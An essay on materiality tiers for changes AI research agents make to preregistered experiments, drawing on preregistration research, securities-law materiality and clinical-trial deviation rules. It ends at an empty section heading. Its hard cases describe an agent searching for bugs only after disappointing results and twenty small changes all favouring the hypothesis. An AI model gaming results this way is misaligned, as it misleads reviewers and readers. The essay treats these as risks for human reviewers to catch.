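# Materiality Tiers for Changes to AI-Run Experiments: Which Deviations Need Human Sign-Off

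## Research plans fixed in advance and the changes AI agents make to them

Materiality tiers sort changes to an experiment by how much each could matter. A team decides beforehand which changes the experimenter may make and record, which ones a person should hear about, and which ones need sign-off, meaning a named person's approval before the change takes effect. People who run clinical trials have long sorted departures from their plans in a similar way. The word "materiality" comes from auditing, where an error is material if it could sway a reader of the accounts. AI systems now run experiments and can propose changes much faster than people can read them, so someone has to decide which changes deserve a person's attention.

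### What a research agent does

A research agent is an AI system that carries out many steps of a study, such as coding, running experiments, analysis and writing, with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five agents one problem at a time to fix in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Each agent reads a survey of earlier methods and a leaderboard of scores so far, searches the web, ranks a few ideas and writes up the best one as a short paper. It then trains the model for about 30 minutes, sends it to a separate program for scoring and posts the result where the other agents can read it. The agents repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours.

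Other teams leave more to the agent. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, described only a broad area in a sentence or two and let the agent choose the question. Five consecutive runs on a laptop went from choosing a question to a revised paper, and their records contain no permission requests. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people wrote the brief, provided access to the literature and once nudged the agent out of a plateau. The agent made the decisions that a research plan normally fixes, picking the hypotheses and settings, writing the code and interpreting the results.

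### Why researchers fix the plan first

A protocol is the written plan of a study, including its analysis plan. It states what the researchers expect, what they will measure, how many runs they will do, which data they will exclude and which test will decide the result. A locked specification is a protocol that researchers fix and time-stamp before they see results, so that later changes are visible. Psychologists call this preregistration and usually do it by posting the plan to a public registry. In computing, the lock is often a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents proposed designs, wrote the scripts and launched the runs. The researchers froze and hashed the plan of every experiment before opening its random seeds,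 the numbers that determine the random events in a simulation.

Fixing the plan in advance limits false positives. Suppose an effect does not exist, and a researcher tests for it at the usual 5% threshold. One test gives a false positive 5% of the time, but twenty independent tests give at least one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a reader who sees only the winning test can't know about the other nineteen. This can happen without cheating, because there are usually several defensible ways to handle outliers or define the outcome, and a researcher who chooses among them after looking at the data will tend to find good reasons for the one that worked. If the plan names one test in advance, the false positive rate stays at 5%.

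Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes psychology's large replication project of 2015, in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies since then have tended to report smaller effects and more null results. This pattern fits the idea that fixing the plan in advance removes false positives, although researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

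Vaccaro studies experiments in which AI agents are the participants, playing economic games or answering questions while a researcher studies how they behave. She argues that the danger of searching for a result depends on both how easy it is to make another attempt and how many defensible choices the design leaves open. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but each attempt requires recruitment, payment and ethics review. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but the test set and metric stay the same. Experiments on AI agents are easy to rerun and also leave many choices open. A researcher can try another configuration in seconds, for pennies, by changing the model, the prompt wording, the randomness setting, or the rules for retrying failed answers and extracting answers from the text. The published paper doesn't show the abandoned attempts.

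To show how much a researcher's choices can change a result, she tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number seen beforehand. She combined nine models with three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 versions of one experiment. She scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have picked a reasonable-looking version and reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or anchoring in reverse.

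Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration brings much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. They hold that it works for traditional experiments because their high cost already discourages researchers from searching for a favorable result. Vaccaro answers that low cost makes searching easier, so preregistration has to discourage it instead. Another objection is that publishing the code is enough, since anyone can cheaply rerun an AI experiment. She replies that a rerun shows whether the same setup gives the same result, but not how many setups the researcher tried first. This seems right, but it also exposes a weakness in preregistration, because a researcher can try many setups and then register only the best one. Her template therefore also asks for the history of pilot tests, though a dishonest researcher can still falsify it.

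Vaccaro's argument mostly applies to agents that *run* experiments too. A half-hour training run takes longer than one question to a chatbot, but an agent can keep starting new runs all night with nobody watching. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly proposes requiring AI scientists to register their hypotheses in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. Vaccaro puts the burden of disclosure on the original researchers because they know everything they tried. That reasoning applies poorly to a paper produced by an agent, because the person who signs it may not know everything the agent tried unless the agent's logs are complete and somebody reads them.

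### Deviations and amendments

A deviation is any departure from the approved protocol, intended or not. An amendment is a change to the protocol itself, which somebody proposes and records before it takes effect.

A deviation departs from the plan without changing it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports a small one. Its protocol required the researchers to enter a certain test result in the registration document before the main runs, but for one model they wrote it in a results file instead, which they counted as a deviation. An amendment changes the plan, and the study then follows the new plan. The first amendment in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of how AI agents hand requirements to one another, renamed some ambiguous fields in the data format. The researchers froze the new version before they had called any model.

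Amending a registration after results arrive can make it unclear what was planned in advance. Fujimura registered four runs, then amended the registration to count an earlier pilot as a fifth when three of the later runs already had results. Fujimura rightly reported the amendment as a deviation. The pilot succeeded like the others, so the main claim changed only from four out of four to five out of five, but a similar late amendment could just as easily add a favorable run and leave out an unfavorable one.

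### Changes that nobody can avoid

A locked plan cannot always stay locked, because the software it depends on can fail or change. Some runs crash. In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) released 482 run records from a language-model project shared between researchers and AI agents, and 31 of those records are of failed or killed runs. A company can retire a model halfway through a study, leaving a protocol that names a model nobody can call any more. It can also alter the model and keep the name, as Vaccaro warns, which is arguably worse because nothing visibly breaks. A parser, the code that extracts an answer from a model's free text, can also fail on a format that nobody foresaw.

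*Patching the Protocol* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of repairs to research plans. It reports three studies in which a language model proposed rules for a task and a program checked them. The researchers fixed a plan for each study in advance, and all three plans needed a repair.

- In the scheduling study the program crashed after writing 37 pairs of test problems. The plan said to redraw any problem that had no feasible schedule, but the code did this only for training problems. The researchers corrected the code, then checked that the 37 existing pairs were unaffected and published the check so that others could rerun it.
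- In the study of payment schemes the budget was 50. Paying each of 20 workers enough to take part cost at least 3 apiece, so 60 in total, and no proposal from anyone could have passed. A trial run exposed this before the experiment began, and the researchers raised the budget to 100. Had they missed it, they might have reported that language models cannot design payment schemes.
- In the task-assignment study, scoring one proposal altered the data on which the program scored the next. Every proposal got the same score. Nothing crashed, and the numbers looked plausible.

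This is a self-audit of three cases, so it provides little evidence of how common each kind of fault is. It does show that refusing every change can be the less honest course, because running the payment study as registered would have produced a false finding despite flawless documentation.

Many legitimate repairs look just like the moves on Vaccaro's list of ways to fish for a result, which includes switching to another version of the model, changing the parsing rule and retrying failed answers. A parser fix made after the results are in might recover good data or discard the answers that went against the hypothesis, and the code edit could be the same in both cases. Teams can limit this kind of fishing with rules. Tian and colleagues allow a repeat run after an infrastructure failure but never because a result looks wrong. Chen, Zhang and Zhang forbid any change to a study's criteria,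 thresholds or scoring once its data exist. Even with such rules, someone still has to judge which kind of change is being made.

### Why people cannot review everything

The simplest policy would send every change to a person. The Anthropic study gives an idea of how many changes that could mean. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chart the methods that the agents proposed for each of the ten problems, from 44 for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is scored) to 221 for sycophancy. The counts add up to 1,660, though the paper elsewhere gives a total of 1,601, a difference too small to matter here.

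If a competent person needs 20 minutes to review one proposal, reviewing 1,660 proposals would take about 553 hours, or nearly 14 40-hour weeks. A single reviewer would spend longer reading the research than the agents spent doing it, since the agents had at most 48 hours per problem, or 480 hours if they had worked on the ten problems one after another. At the $150 an hour that the study paid its human researchers, the reviews would cost about $83,000. Five agents working the full 48 hours on all ten problems would cost about $9,600 in model fees, at the paper's estimate of $4 per agent per hour.

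The 20 minutes is a guess, of course. At five minutes the total is still 138 hours, and five minutes is not long for checking training code. A proposed method is also a small experiment in its own right rather than a change to a locked protocol, so the count only stands in for the number of decisions that would land on a reviewer's desk. But it allows for one review apiece, and methods change after review. (In the study itself a separate monitor, running on the same AI model as the agents, approved the code, and any edit needed fresh approval.)

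A review policy can fail by overloading reviewers with trivial requests or by letting important changes through unnoticed. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), an experiment on whether AI agents pick up rule-breaking from other agents, lists the changes made before its main run in one table. One row records that a tool registered as "submit_report" was renamed "submit". Another records a change to when agents learn that a teammate has posted a message. In the first pilot, none of the 36 Claude and GPT agents read the message, because the notice came after they had decided to submit. Without that change, the experiment would have had no working treatment for those agents. The two rows look similar, so a reviewer who has just approved forty renamings may well approve a change like the second one without noticing its importance.

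Careful teams also miss important changes. The protocol of *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers portray AI capabilities, required agreement between coders of at least 0.80 on a standard scale. The check returned 0.896, so the team continued. The paper reports that actual agreement on the primary model was 0.681, and the team openly acknowledged that its plan had required it to stop. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a worse example in its list of threats, in which a team changes the primary outcome after data collection has begun because too many scores are at the top of the scale, and leaves the change out of the published report.

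A stricter rule about which changes need review lets fewer through unchecked but adds to the reviewers' backlog. Tiers are meant to avoid this tradeoff by directing reviewers' time to the changes that matter most, which works only if someone can tell which tier a change belongs in.

### What already exists

A short search of preprints up to 5 December 2026 found no tier scheme from a standards body for protocol changes that research agents propose. The search did not cover standards bodies' own websites, so such a scheme may exist.

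Individual teams have published parts of such a scheme. Tian and colleagues come closest, with specifications that list which settings must stay the same and which may vary, with a rule for each. The agent works freely inside those limits and stops to ask the researchers about any deviation outside them. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a laboratory agent. A person approves a campaign of measurements once, including its method and budget, and the agent may then remeasure failed samples but not exceed the budget. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, use three tiers of amendment (typographic, clarifying and substantive), and anyone proposing an amendment must declare whether they had already seen the relevant results. However, these tiers govern changes to Zhou and Yu's own measurement protocol, not requests from an agent.

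*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out three levels of approval for AI agents in general: proceed and log, notify the user, or wait for permission. It sorts actions mainly by risk, cost and reversibility. These criteria work for sending emails but fit research less well, because a change to an analysis script is easy to undo and can still turn a null result into a finding.

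## What makes a change material

Sorting changes by importance requires a test of importance, and US securities law has used the same one since 1976.

### The reasonable shareholder

National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. A shareholder, Northway, sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. An appeals court sided with Northway and defined a material fact as anything a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

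The U.S. Supreme Court, in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), rejected that definition as too broad. If nearly anything can count as material, the justices reasoned, managers who fear lawsuits may "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Under the Court's test, a missing fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. The test doesn't require proof that the fact would have changed the vote, only that it would likely have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to the shareholder.

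The Court judged the omission of the chairman's name against the "total mix" of information. The statement had already disclosed the 34% stake and the five board seats, so the name added less, and the Court refused to call its omission material without a trial. It noted that leaving out the stake and the seats would unquestionably have been material. Likewise, losing one run usually matters in an experiment with three runs but rarely in one with 500.

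The Court also resolved doubts in favor of the shareholders, because managers control what goes into the statement. An agent usually writes the description of its own change, which is a similar reason to treat doubtful changes as material.

### Why a percentage is not enough

The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, accept 5% as a first step in judging whether an accounting error is material, but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances (*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*, 1999). A smaller error can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, affects compliance with a loan agreement or raises executives' bonuses. The staff were objecting to the practice of many companies and auditors, who treated an error below 5% as immaterial unless something egregious lay behind it, such as executives taking company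 money. The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a Commission rule.

Research has similar tipping points. When a p-value is 0.051, a 2% increase in the estimated effect lowers it to about 0.047, which makes the finding significant under the usual 5% rule. The same increase does almost nothing when the p-value is 0.40.

The staff also tell auditors to judge each error separately and then all of them together. An error can be material even if another offsets it. If a company overstates its revenue and expenses by the same amount, the profit is correct but the accounts are still misleading. Similarly, if an experimenter inflates a new method's score and the baseline's by the same amount, the gap between them is correct, but either score will mislead anyone who uses it alone.

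The SEC staff treats deliberate errors separately. In remarks quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, complained about companies that recorded errors on purpose within a percentage ceiling and then called them immaterial. The staff answered that intent does not make an error material but can be strong evidence that it is, since managers who deliberately adjust a figure presumably expect somebody to care about the difference. The staff added that even an immaterial error can be unlawful if it is deliberate, because companies have a separate duty to keep accurate books. A research team could make the same distinction by logging every change, however small, and using materiality only to decide who has to review it.

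### A definition for experiments

A material change is a deviation or amendment that could alter what a competent reader concludes from the study, or the safety of running it. A change that halves the size of an effect, or shows that it holds for only one model, alters the conclusion even if the main result stays significant. The competent reader has the same role as the reasonable shareholder in securities law, so it doesn't matter whether the agent or its supervisor finds the change interesting.

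The word "could" needs a limit. Read literally, it is at least as loose as the "might" that the Court rejected, since almost any code edit could alter a result somehow. (The clinical-trial definition of an important deviation also uses "might", but pairs it with "significantly".) The Court's "substantial likelihood" is arguably too strict here, because calling a fact material in securities law can expose a company to damages, while calling a change material here takes perhaps 20 minutes of a reviewer's time. That time seems worth spending on a change with a 10% chance of overturning the main finding. "Could" is best read as a realistic chance, with a lower threshold for safety because a team can correct a paper more easily than it can undo harm. The exact threshold depends on how much review time the team has.

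### Judging a deviation by its effect on the test

Psychologists face the same problem with preregistered studies. Daniël Lakens, who writes on statistical methods, judges a deviation by how it affects the validity of the inference and the severity of the test. A severe test is likely to prove a prediction wrong if it is wrong and right if it is right (*Preregistration and Transparency*, a chapter in his textbook). In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), he argues that deviations can raise or lower severity, and can also make an inference more valid. He covers five reasons to deviate: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, untested assumptions that fail, and false auxiliary hypotheses (background claims that the test relies on).

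The chapter gives an example of each direction. Suppose some participants are too drunk to respond meaningfully, and the plan doesn't cover this. Most researchers would say that removing them makes the test more severe, since random answers can hide a real effect. Now suppose a two-sided test, which looks for an effect in either direction, gives a p-value of 0.08. The researcher then switches to a one-sided test in the direction the data went and reports 0.04. Someone who does this whenever the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.10 has a false positive rate of 10% instead of 5%.

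Both changes are material, but only the switch to a one-sided test is bad. A change can therefore need sign-off without being bad, and a good reviewer may approve most of the material changes an agent proposes.

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, doubts that anyone can judge how severe a test is once the plan allows deviations. False positive rates describe what would happen if researchers repeated the whole procedure many times. Each repetition would produce a different sample, which might prompt a different well-meant change to the plan. Nobody can list all those changes, so the false positive rate rises by an unknown amount. This is a strong argument against letting researchers fix whatever looks wrong in the data. It is much weaker when the reason for a change has nothing to do with the data, as when a server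 fails. A team can also write down its permitted responses in advance and estimate the error rate of the whole procedure, including those responses.

*Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) focuses more on how researchers report deviations. It provides a table with one row per deviation, listing its type, reason and timing, the original wording, what the researchers did instead, and how the deviation affects a reader's interpretation. The timing column has five stages, from before data collection to after the planned results are known. The last column is a written materiality judgment. In the paper's example, the researchers had planned to divide age by 10 so that effects would be per decade, but didn't. They rated the impact as small because they had not yet seen the results and dividing by 10 changes only the units.

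A separate part of the table covers unregistered steps, which are decisions the plan left open. In one study, the plan didn't specify whether to treat a county's rurality as categorical or continuous. The researchers settled this after seeing results, so they reported both versions, which led to the same findings. An agent will take many such steps, because few plans specify every line of code. These steps can affect a conclusion as much as deviations from the plan can, so a team should sort them by the same test.

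Willroth and Atherton cite a review of 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal. Twenty-five deviated from their plans, and 36% of those reported no deviations. Some authors explained that they had considered the details too irrelevant to mention. They had made their own materiality judgments, which readers could not check. Willroth and Atherton recommend reporting every deviation. In their survey of 34 journal editors, disclosed deviations slightly improved the average opinion of a paper, while undisclosed ones badly damaged it. The sample included only a fifth of the editors they contacted, so it may overrepresent those who care about preregistration.

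### What materiality does not measure

The numerical size of a change is easier to observe than its materiality but is a poor substitute for it, and the number of lines edited is even worse. In the age example, leaving out the division makes every age coefficient ten times smaller but affects no conclusion.

Reversibility is also separate from materiality. Deleting unneeded temporary files is irreversible but immaterial, while an edit to an exclusion rule takes seconds to undo but may decide the result. Reversibility does affect when a person needs to review a change. A team can review a reversible change at any time before it publishes, but it needs to review a plan to overwrite the raw data before the agent acts. However, if the team has seen the results of a code change, it will still know them after restoring the old code.

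A change can also be material even if it is unlikely to contain a mistake. In the study of payment schemes described earlier, raising the unworkable budget was plainly correct, but it was still material because it determined what the study could find. Conversely, an agent that rewrites its plotting code may well introduce a bug, but a bug that only misplaces a legend doesn't matter. A team deciding where to spend review time should estimate separately how likely an error is and how much it would matter.

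Whether a change was planned makes little difference to whether it is material. *Frontier Lag* missed its own stopping rule by accident, but ignoring the rule deliberately would have left readers with the same unreliable coding. Intent can still be evidence that a change is material, as the SEC's staff argued. For example, twenty deliberate adjustments that each fall just below a reporting limit should worry a reviewer more than twenty scattered mistakes.

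### Four hard cases

The figures in these cases are invented.

An agent compares a new training method with a baseline on 100 problems each. The protocol counts a score of 7 or more as a pass, but the code uses "> 7". With that code, the new method passes 52 problems and the baseline 50, for a p-value of about 0.78. The agent adds one character, making it ">= 7", and the counts become 66 and 51, with a p-value of about 0.03. The fix is correct and makes the code match the protocol. It is still material because that line decides every pass and fail, and it would be material even if the result had not changed. The reviewer should also ask what prompted the search for the bug, because an agent that looks for bugs after a disappointing result and stops after a pleasing one will produce biased findings even if every fix is correct.

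Another agent rewrites 4,000 lines of code so that its experiments run on eight processors instead of one. If every estimate stays the same, the change is immaterial to the conclusions, however large it is. But splitting a calculation across processors can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes rounding, and small differences can grow during training. To check for this, the agent can rerun some pilot experiments through the old and new code and compare the outputs, without opening the main results. Until then, the rewrite has a realistic chance of affecting the conclusions. If the outputs match, that chance is much smaller. The safety half of the definition needs a separate check. If the new processors are on a machine with open internet access, the rewrite may need sign-off even if it doesn't change any estimates.

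The third case involves twenty small changes. The estimated effect is 1.5 points with a standard error of 1, so the p-value is about 0.13. Each change adds 0.03 points, or 2% of the effect, which is well below a 5% threshold. Together they add 0.6 points, which raises the estimate to 2.1 and lowers the p-value to about 0.04. If the changes had pushed in random directions, they would typically have moved the estimate by only about 0.13 points in total. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the chance that all twenty would favor the hypothesis is about one in a million, so such a pattern is a reason to investigate.

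Small changes should therefore be judged together, as the SEC's staff require for accounting errors. The current code should be compared with the locked specification rather than with yesterday's code. Adding up the changes' separate effects isn't enough, because changes can interact. Suppose one edit saves each model answer under its question number to avoid paying for it twice, and another gives both experimental conditions the same question numbers. Each edit is harmless alone, but together they cause the second condition to silently receive the first condition's answers, so the experiment finds no difference. Running the complete locked and current versions side by side can expose this, provided they don't share the saved answers.

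In the fourth case, an agent decides to exclude every run in which a length limit cut off the model's answer. The code, the remaining data and the estimate would be identical whether it adopted this rule before or after seeing any results. If it adopts the rule beforehand, the false positive rate stays at 5%. If it applies the rule only when the full data show nothing significant, it gets a second chance at a false positive, and the rate rises to between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the two analyses overlap. A competent reader who knows the timing would trust the result less if the rule was adopted afterwards, so timing is part of the change, and later adoption is more serious.

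Rubin points out that the philosopher Karl Popper measured the severity of a test by how much more probable the evidence is given the hypothesis and background knowledge than given background knowledge alone. When someone chose an exclusion rule does not affect this ratio. But an experiment that reports p-values relies on error rates, and the timing of that choice does affect them.

People often can't prove when they made a decision. *Multi-Stage Registration* describes a researcher who removed data before analyzing it. His readers can only take his word for the timing because ordinary preregistration doesn't record it. With a complete log, a reviewer can tell whether an agent had opened the results file before making a decision. But agents often watch scores arrive during a run, so this may not establish whether the agent had seen the results, and the protocol should define what counts as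 seeing them.

### Judging a change before its effects are known

Whether a change alters the conclusion depends on data that may not exist yet. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, because it seems to mean that people can only know which changes were material after the study is over, when sign-off is no longer useful.

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem with facts that shareholders weren't told before voting on a deal. The justices wrote that a court would ideally determine whether shareholders would have approved the deal had they known everything, but that nobody can establish this with certainty. They instead asked how significant the missing fact would have been to a shareholder deciding how to vote. The definition for experiments likewise concerns what a change *could* do, given the information available when the agent proposes it. A change to the pass mark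 was material when the agent made it, even if the final data turn out to contain no scores near the mark.

A team can often estimate what a change could do. The simplest way is to trace which results depend on the altered code or setting, but simulation is more informative. *Preregistration and Transparency* quotes the psychologist Bakan, who advised students in the 1960s to fill in their results tables with made-up data before collecting any. An agent can do this at scale by running the original and changed analyses on 1,000 artificial data sets, some with an effect and some without, and counting how often the two analyses disagree. If they disagree on 80, the change is material whatever the real data later show. If they never disagree, it is probably immaterial for data of that kind. The team can run this test before anyone sees the real results, so the direction of the finding can't influence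 the choice of tier.

The objection still has some force, because people only simulate problems they have thought of. In the task-assignment study described earlier, scoring one proposal altered the data used to score the next, and a simulation that scored a single proposal per data set would have missed this effect. A team also cannot simulate the effects of a model change that a company makes without announcing it. When nobody can say with confidence what a change could do, the Court's rule about doubt suggests treating it as material until its effects are known.

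## Important and other deviations in clinical trials

People who run clinical trials sort deviations into important ones and all others. The class mostly determines how quickly a site (a hospital or clinic taking part in the trial) reports a deviation, who reviews it and how much anyone writes about it. The sponsor, often a drug company, is responsible for the trial as a whole. An investigator, usually a doctor, runs it at one site. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, protects the participants.

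### The definitions

The definitions come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the drug industry agree on common guidelines. The ICH's 1996 guideline on writing up a trial, E3, called for an account of important deviations but gave only examples of them. A flowchart in E3 also used the term "protocol violation" without defining it.

*ICH guideline E3* (2012), the European Medicines Agency's release of the ICH's E3(R1) questions and answers, defines a protocol deviation as any "change, divergence, or departure" from the design or procedures set out in the protocol. Important deviations are those that "may significantly impact the completeness, accuracy, and/or reliability of the study data" or "may significantly affect a subject's rights, safety, or well-being". Sponsors can adapt the ICH's examples to their own trial, because what counts as important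 depends partly on the trial's design and planned analyses. The ICH also encouraged sponsors to stop using "violation", which can have other meanings in regulation.

US regulations do not define protocol deviations or provide a system for classifying them. Shah's *Protocol Deviations* reports that, as a result, organizations used different labels, such as major, minor, critical and noncritical, and sponsors found it hard to compare sites.

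The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a common system in December 2024. Its draft guidance, *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), adopts the ICH definitions and recommends the term "important" in place of "major", "critical" and "significant". The FDA's website still listed the guidance as a draft on 25 August 2026. Even a final version would be mostly recommendations, although the text also restates some binding regulations.

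The FDA counts related documents, such as the statistical analysis plan, as part of the protocol. Switching to a different statistical test without approval is therefore a deviation, just as giving the wrong dose is.

### From the protocol to the final report

Before a trial starts, the sponsor identifies what the ICH calls critical-to-quality factors, the features of a study that are fundamental to protecting participants, to getting reliable results and to the decisions people will base on those results. The FDA's examples include accurate use of certain eligibility criteria, sound randomization and proper measurement of specific endpoints (the outcomes a trial is designed to measure). In general, a deviation is important if it could affect one of these factors. If a blood test is missed, checking whether that test is on the sponsor's list is easier than judging from scratch whether missing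 it could matter.

The sponsor then states in the protocol which types of deviation will count as important, and tells investigators how and when to report each class. The FDA suggests reporting important deviations within a set number of days, which it leaves to the sponsor, and the others when the site monitor next visits. (A monitor checks a site's work and records for the sponsor.)

Suppose a trial tests a new painkiller after surgery. The main outcome is pain on day 14, rated on a ten-point scale, and a liver test on day 7 checks for harm. If a nurse forgets the liver test, the site has to tell the sponsor within, say, three days. If a patient skips an optional questionnaire about sleep, the site makes a note, and the monitor reads it on their next visit to the site.

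Under the draft, the sponsor's database should list every deviation, with a field showing whether the sponsor judged it important. The main text of the trial's final report discusses only the important deviations, and an appendix lists the participants who had them, by site. The FDA's reviewers can then read a short account first and still check the sponsor's classifications against the full list.

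### Examples on each side of the line

Breaking the randomization scheme is an important deviation because random assignment makes the groups comparable. The FDA also considers it an important deviation to give the wrong treatment or dose, enroll someone who fails a key eligibility criterion, or reveal too early which treatment a participant received. Its examples include deviations that endanger participants but may not affect the findings, such as leaking private health information or continuing to give the drug to someone who meets the criteria for stopping it.

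Its examples of other deviations include small departures from a visit window, the range of dates within which a participant should come in. Several closely resemble important deviations. Failing to obtain informed consent is important, but a missing initial on one page of a signed consent form is not. Skipping a procedure is important if it monitors safety or measures a primary or secondary endpoint, and otherwise usually isn't. Someone who knew only that "a procedure was missed" or "there was a problem with the consent form" could not tell whether the deviation was important.

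The FDA doesn't say how late a visit can be and still count as a small delay. A fixed number of days would not suit every trial, since a week's delay could ruin a measurement of how fast a drug leaves the blood but make no difference to a five-year survival rate. The sponsor has to set the limit, which is one reason to put the list in the protocol.

### When small deviations add up

Small deviations, like small accounting errors, also have to be judged together. The FDA wants sponsors to review the deviations they did not class as important, and to reclassify them if their type or number warrants it. If similar deviations recur, the sponsor or investigator should look for the underlying cause. A sponsor should consider closing a site that can't stop them.

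In the painkiller trial, suppose pain fades by 0.1 points a day without any treatment. A patient who arrives four days late will score about 0.4 points lower than on day 14, which changes the average of a 100-patient group by only 0.004 points. But if 50 of the 100 patients on the drug arrive four days late and everyone on the placebo arrives on time, the late visits alone will lower the drug group's average by 0.2 points. If the drug's true effect is 0.5 points, the trial will overstate it by 40%.

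If 50 patients in *each* group came late, the two errors would cancel out, even with twice as many late visits. A threshold on total late visits would flag this harmless pattern sooner than the harmful one. In a blinded trial, staff who don't know which patients received the drug can't tell the patterns apart until later.

Galuchie, Stewart and Meloni (2021), in *Protocol Deviations*, recommend writing down beforehand the thresholds at which unimportant deviations may become important. They wrote on behalf of TransCelerate, a group of drug companies that develops shared methods for running trials. Under the EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice*, the ICH's general standard for conducting trials, sponsors should similarly set acceptable ranges in advance for risks to the critical factors, where relevant. For example, a sponsor might allow up to 5% of participants to lack a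 day-14 pain score. If the trial goes outside a range, the sponsor investigates whether there is a systemic problem.

Setting thresholds in advance also protects the results from bias by the people who classify deviations. Galuchie and colleagues note that important deviations help determine which participants to leave out of the "per protocol" analysis, which covers only those who followed the plan closely enough. Reclassifying a deviation can therefore change an estimate. Galuchie and colleagues allow reclassification in both directions, and the FDA lets sponsors update the list of important deviations as data accumulate. Both policies are sensible because nobody can foresee every problem, but someone who reclassifies deviations after seeing outcomes has the same freedom as a researcher who picks exclusion rules after seeing them. A sponsor can limit this freedom by having people who don't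 know the outcomes reclassify deviations and by keeping every version of the list.

### Who decides

Under the FDA's draft, investigators in drug trials report every deviation they know of to the sponsor and flag the ones they think are important. The sponsor's own decision about which deviations are important goes in the database. Investigators also send important deviations to the ethics board, which should review them as soon as possible for any effect on participants' safety or the conduct of the study. They do not need to report other deviations to the board immediately unless there is an immediate hazard.

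Industry groups objected to parts of the FDA guidance. *Stakeholders seek clarity, use of international standards in FDA protocol deviations guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the Association of Clinical Research Organizations (ACRO), whose members run trials for sponsors, argued that a single investigator usually can't see the trends across a trial that help to determine importance. This is a good argument where small deviations accumulate, because an investigator with two late visits has no way to know that 30 other sites have two late visits each. It is weaker for a single serious error. ACRO itself agreed that an investigator who notices a mistake involving eligibility, endpoints or safety should contact the sponsor as soon as possible.

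The drug industry's lobby group, PhRMA, asked the FDA to request reports of only important deviations, pointing out that an earlier change to the rules on safety reports had reduced the number of uninformative ones. The US Supreme Court had a similar worry about burying shareholders in trivial information. But a row in a database takes much less of a reader's attention than an alert, because the reader can filter it out. If sponsors reported only the deviations they had judged important, the FDA would have no easy way to find the ones they had misjudged.

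Galuchie and colleagues instead propose that, ideally, whoever finds a deviation classifies it immediately and someone else on the study team then confirms the classification. This gets a quick answer from the person who knows the details without making that answer final.

### Keeping other problems out of the count

Clinical trials follow both their own protocols and a general standard called good clinical practice. Some sites record every lapse from the standard as a protocol deviation, which the FDA warns against. For example, a monitor might find that a staff member hasn't signed the delegation log, which records who does which job at the site. Somebody should get the signature, but the protocol probably doesn't cover the log, so the missing signature isn't a protocol deviation. Counting such lapses would make the list of deviations less useful and add to the events that sponsors, ethics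 boards and the FDA have to deal with, so the site should handle them through a separate process.

Galuchie and colleagues had given the same example three years earlier. In surveys and interviews, their working group found that people interpreted the ICH definitions differently. Some recorded problems that might have happened but hadn't, and others left out real deviations because nobody was to blame. The group proposed three tests: something must have happened, it must relate to the protocol or a document the protocol refers to, and fault must play no part in the decision. A blood sample that breaks on the way to the laboratory is therefore a deviation even if everyone was careful.

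They also proposed adding the word "key" to the definition of an important deviation, so that it would cover effects on the reliability of key study data rather than study data in general. They left the part about participants' rights, safety and well-being unchanged. Their main reason was that too many reports create noise, which can delay the discovery of a real danger to patients. They also noted that regulators already told sponsors to focus their monitoring on critical data, and argued that the same principle should apply to deviations.

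The argument about noise is reasonable, even though the authors' employers would have less work if fewer deviations counted as important. The definition in TransCelerate's *Protocol Deviations Solutions* still includes the word "key", while those in the FDA's draft and E6(R3) do not. In practice the difference may be small, because the FDA says important deviations should generally be those that could affect critical-to-quality factors.

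The word "key" would still matter in some cases. Suppose the painkiller trial also records patients' sleep with a wristband, just out of interest, and a software fault corrupts all the readings. The fault significantly affects the reliability of study data, so it is important under a literal reading of the ICH definition. It probably isn't important under TransCelerate's, because the sleep readings are not key to the trial. But another researcher might download the data to study sleep, so a team that uses the word "key" should attach a warning to any faulty data it plans to share.

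### What sites actually report

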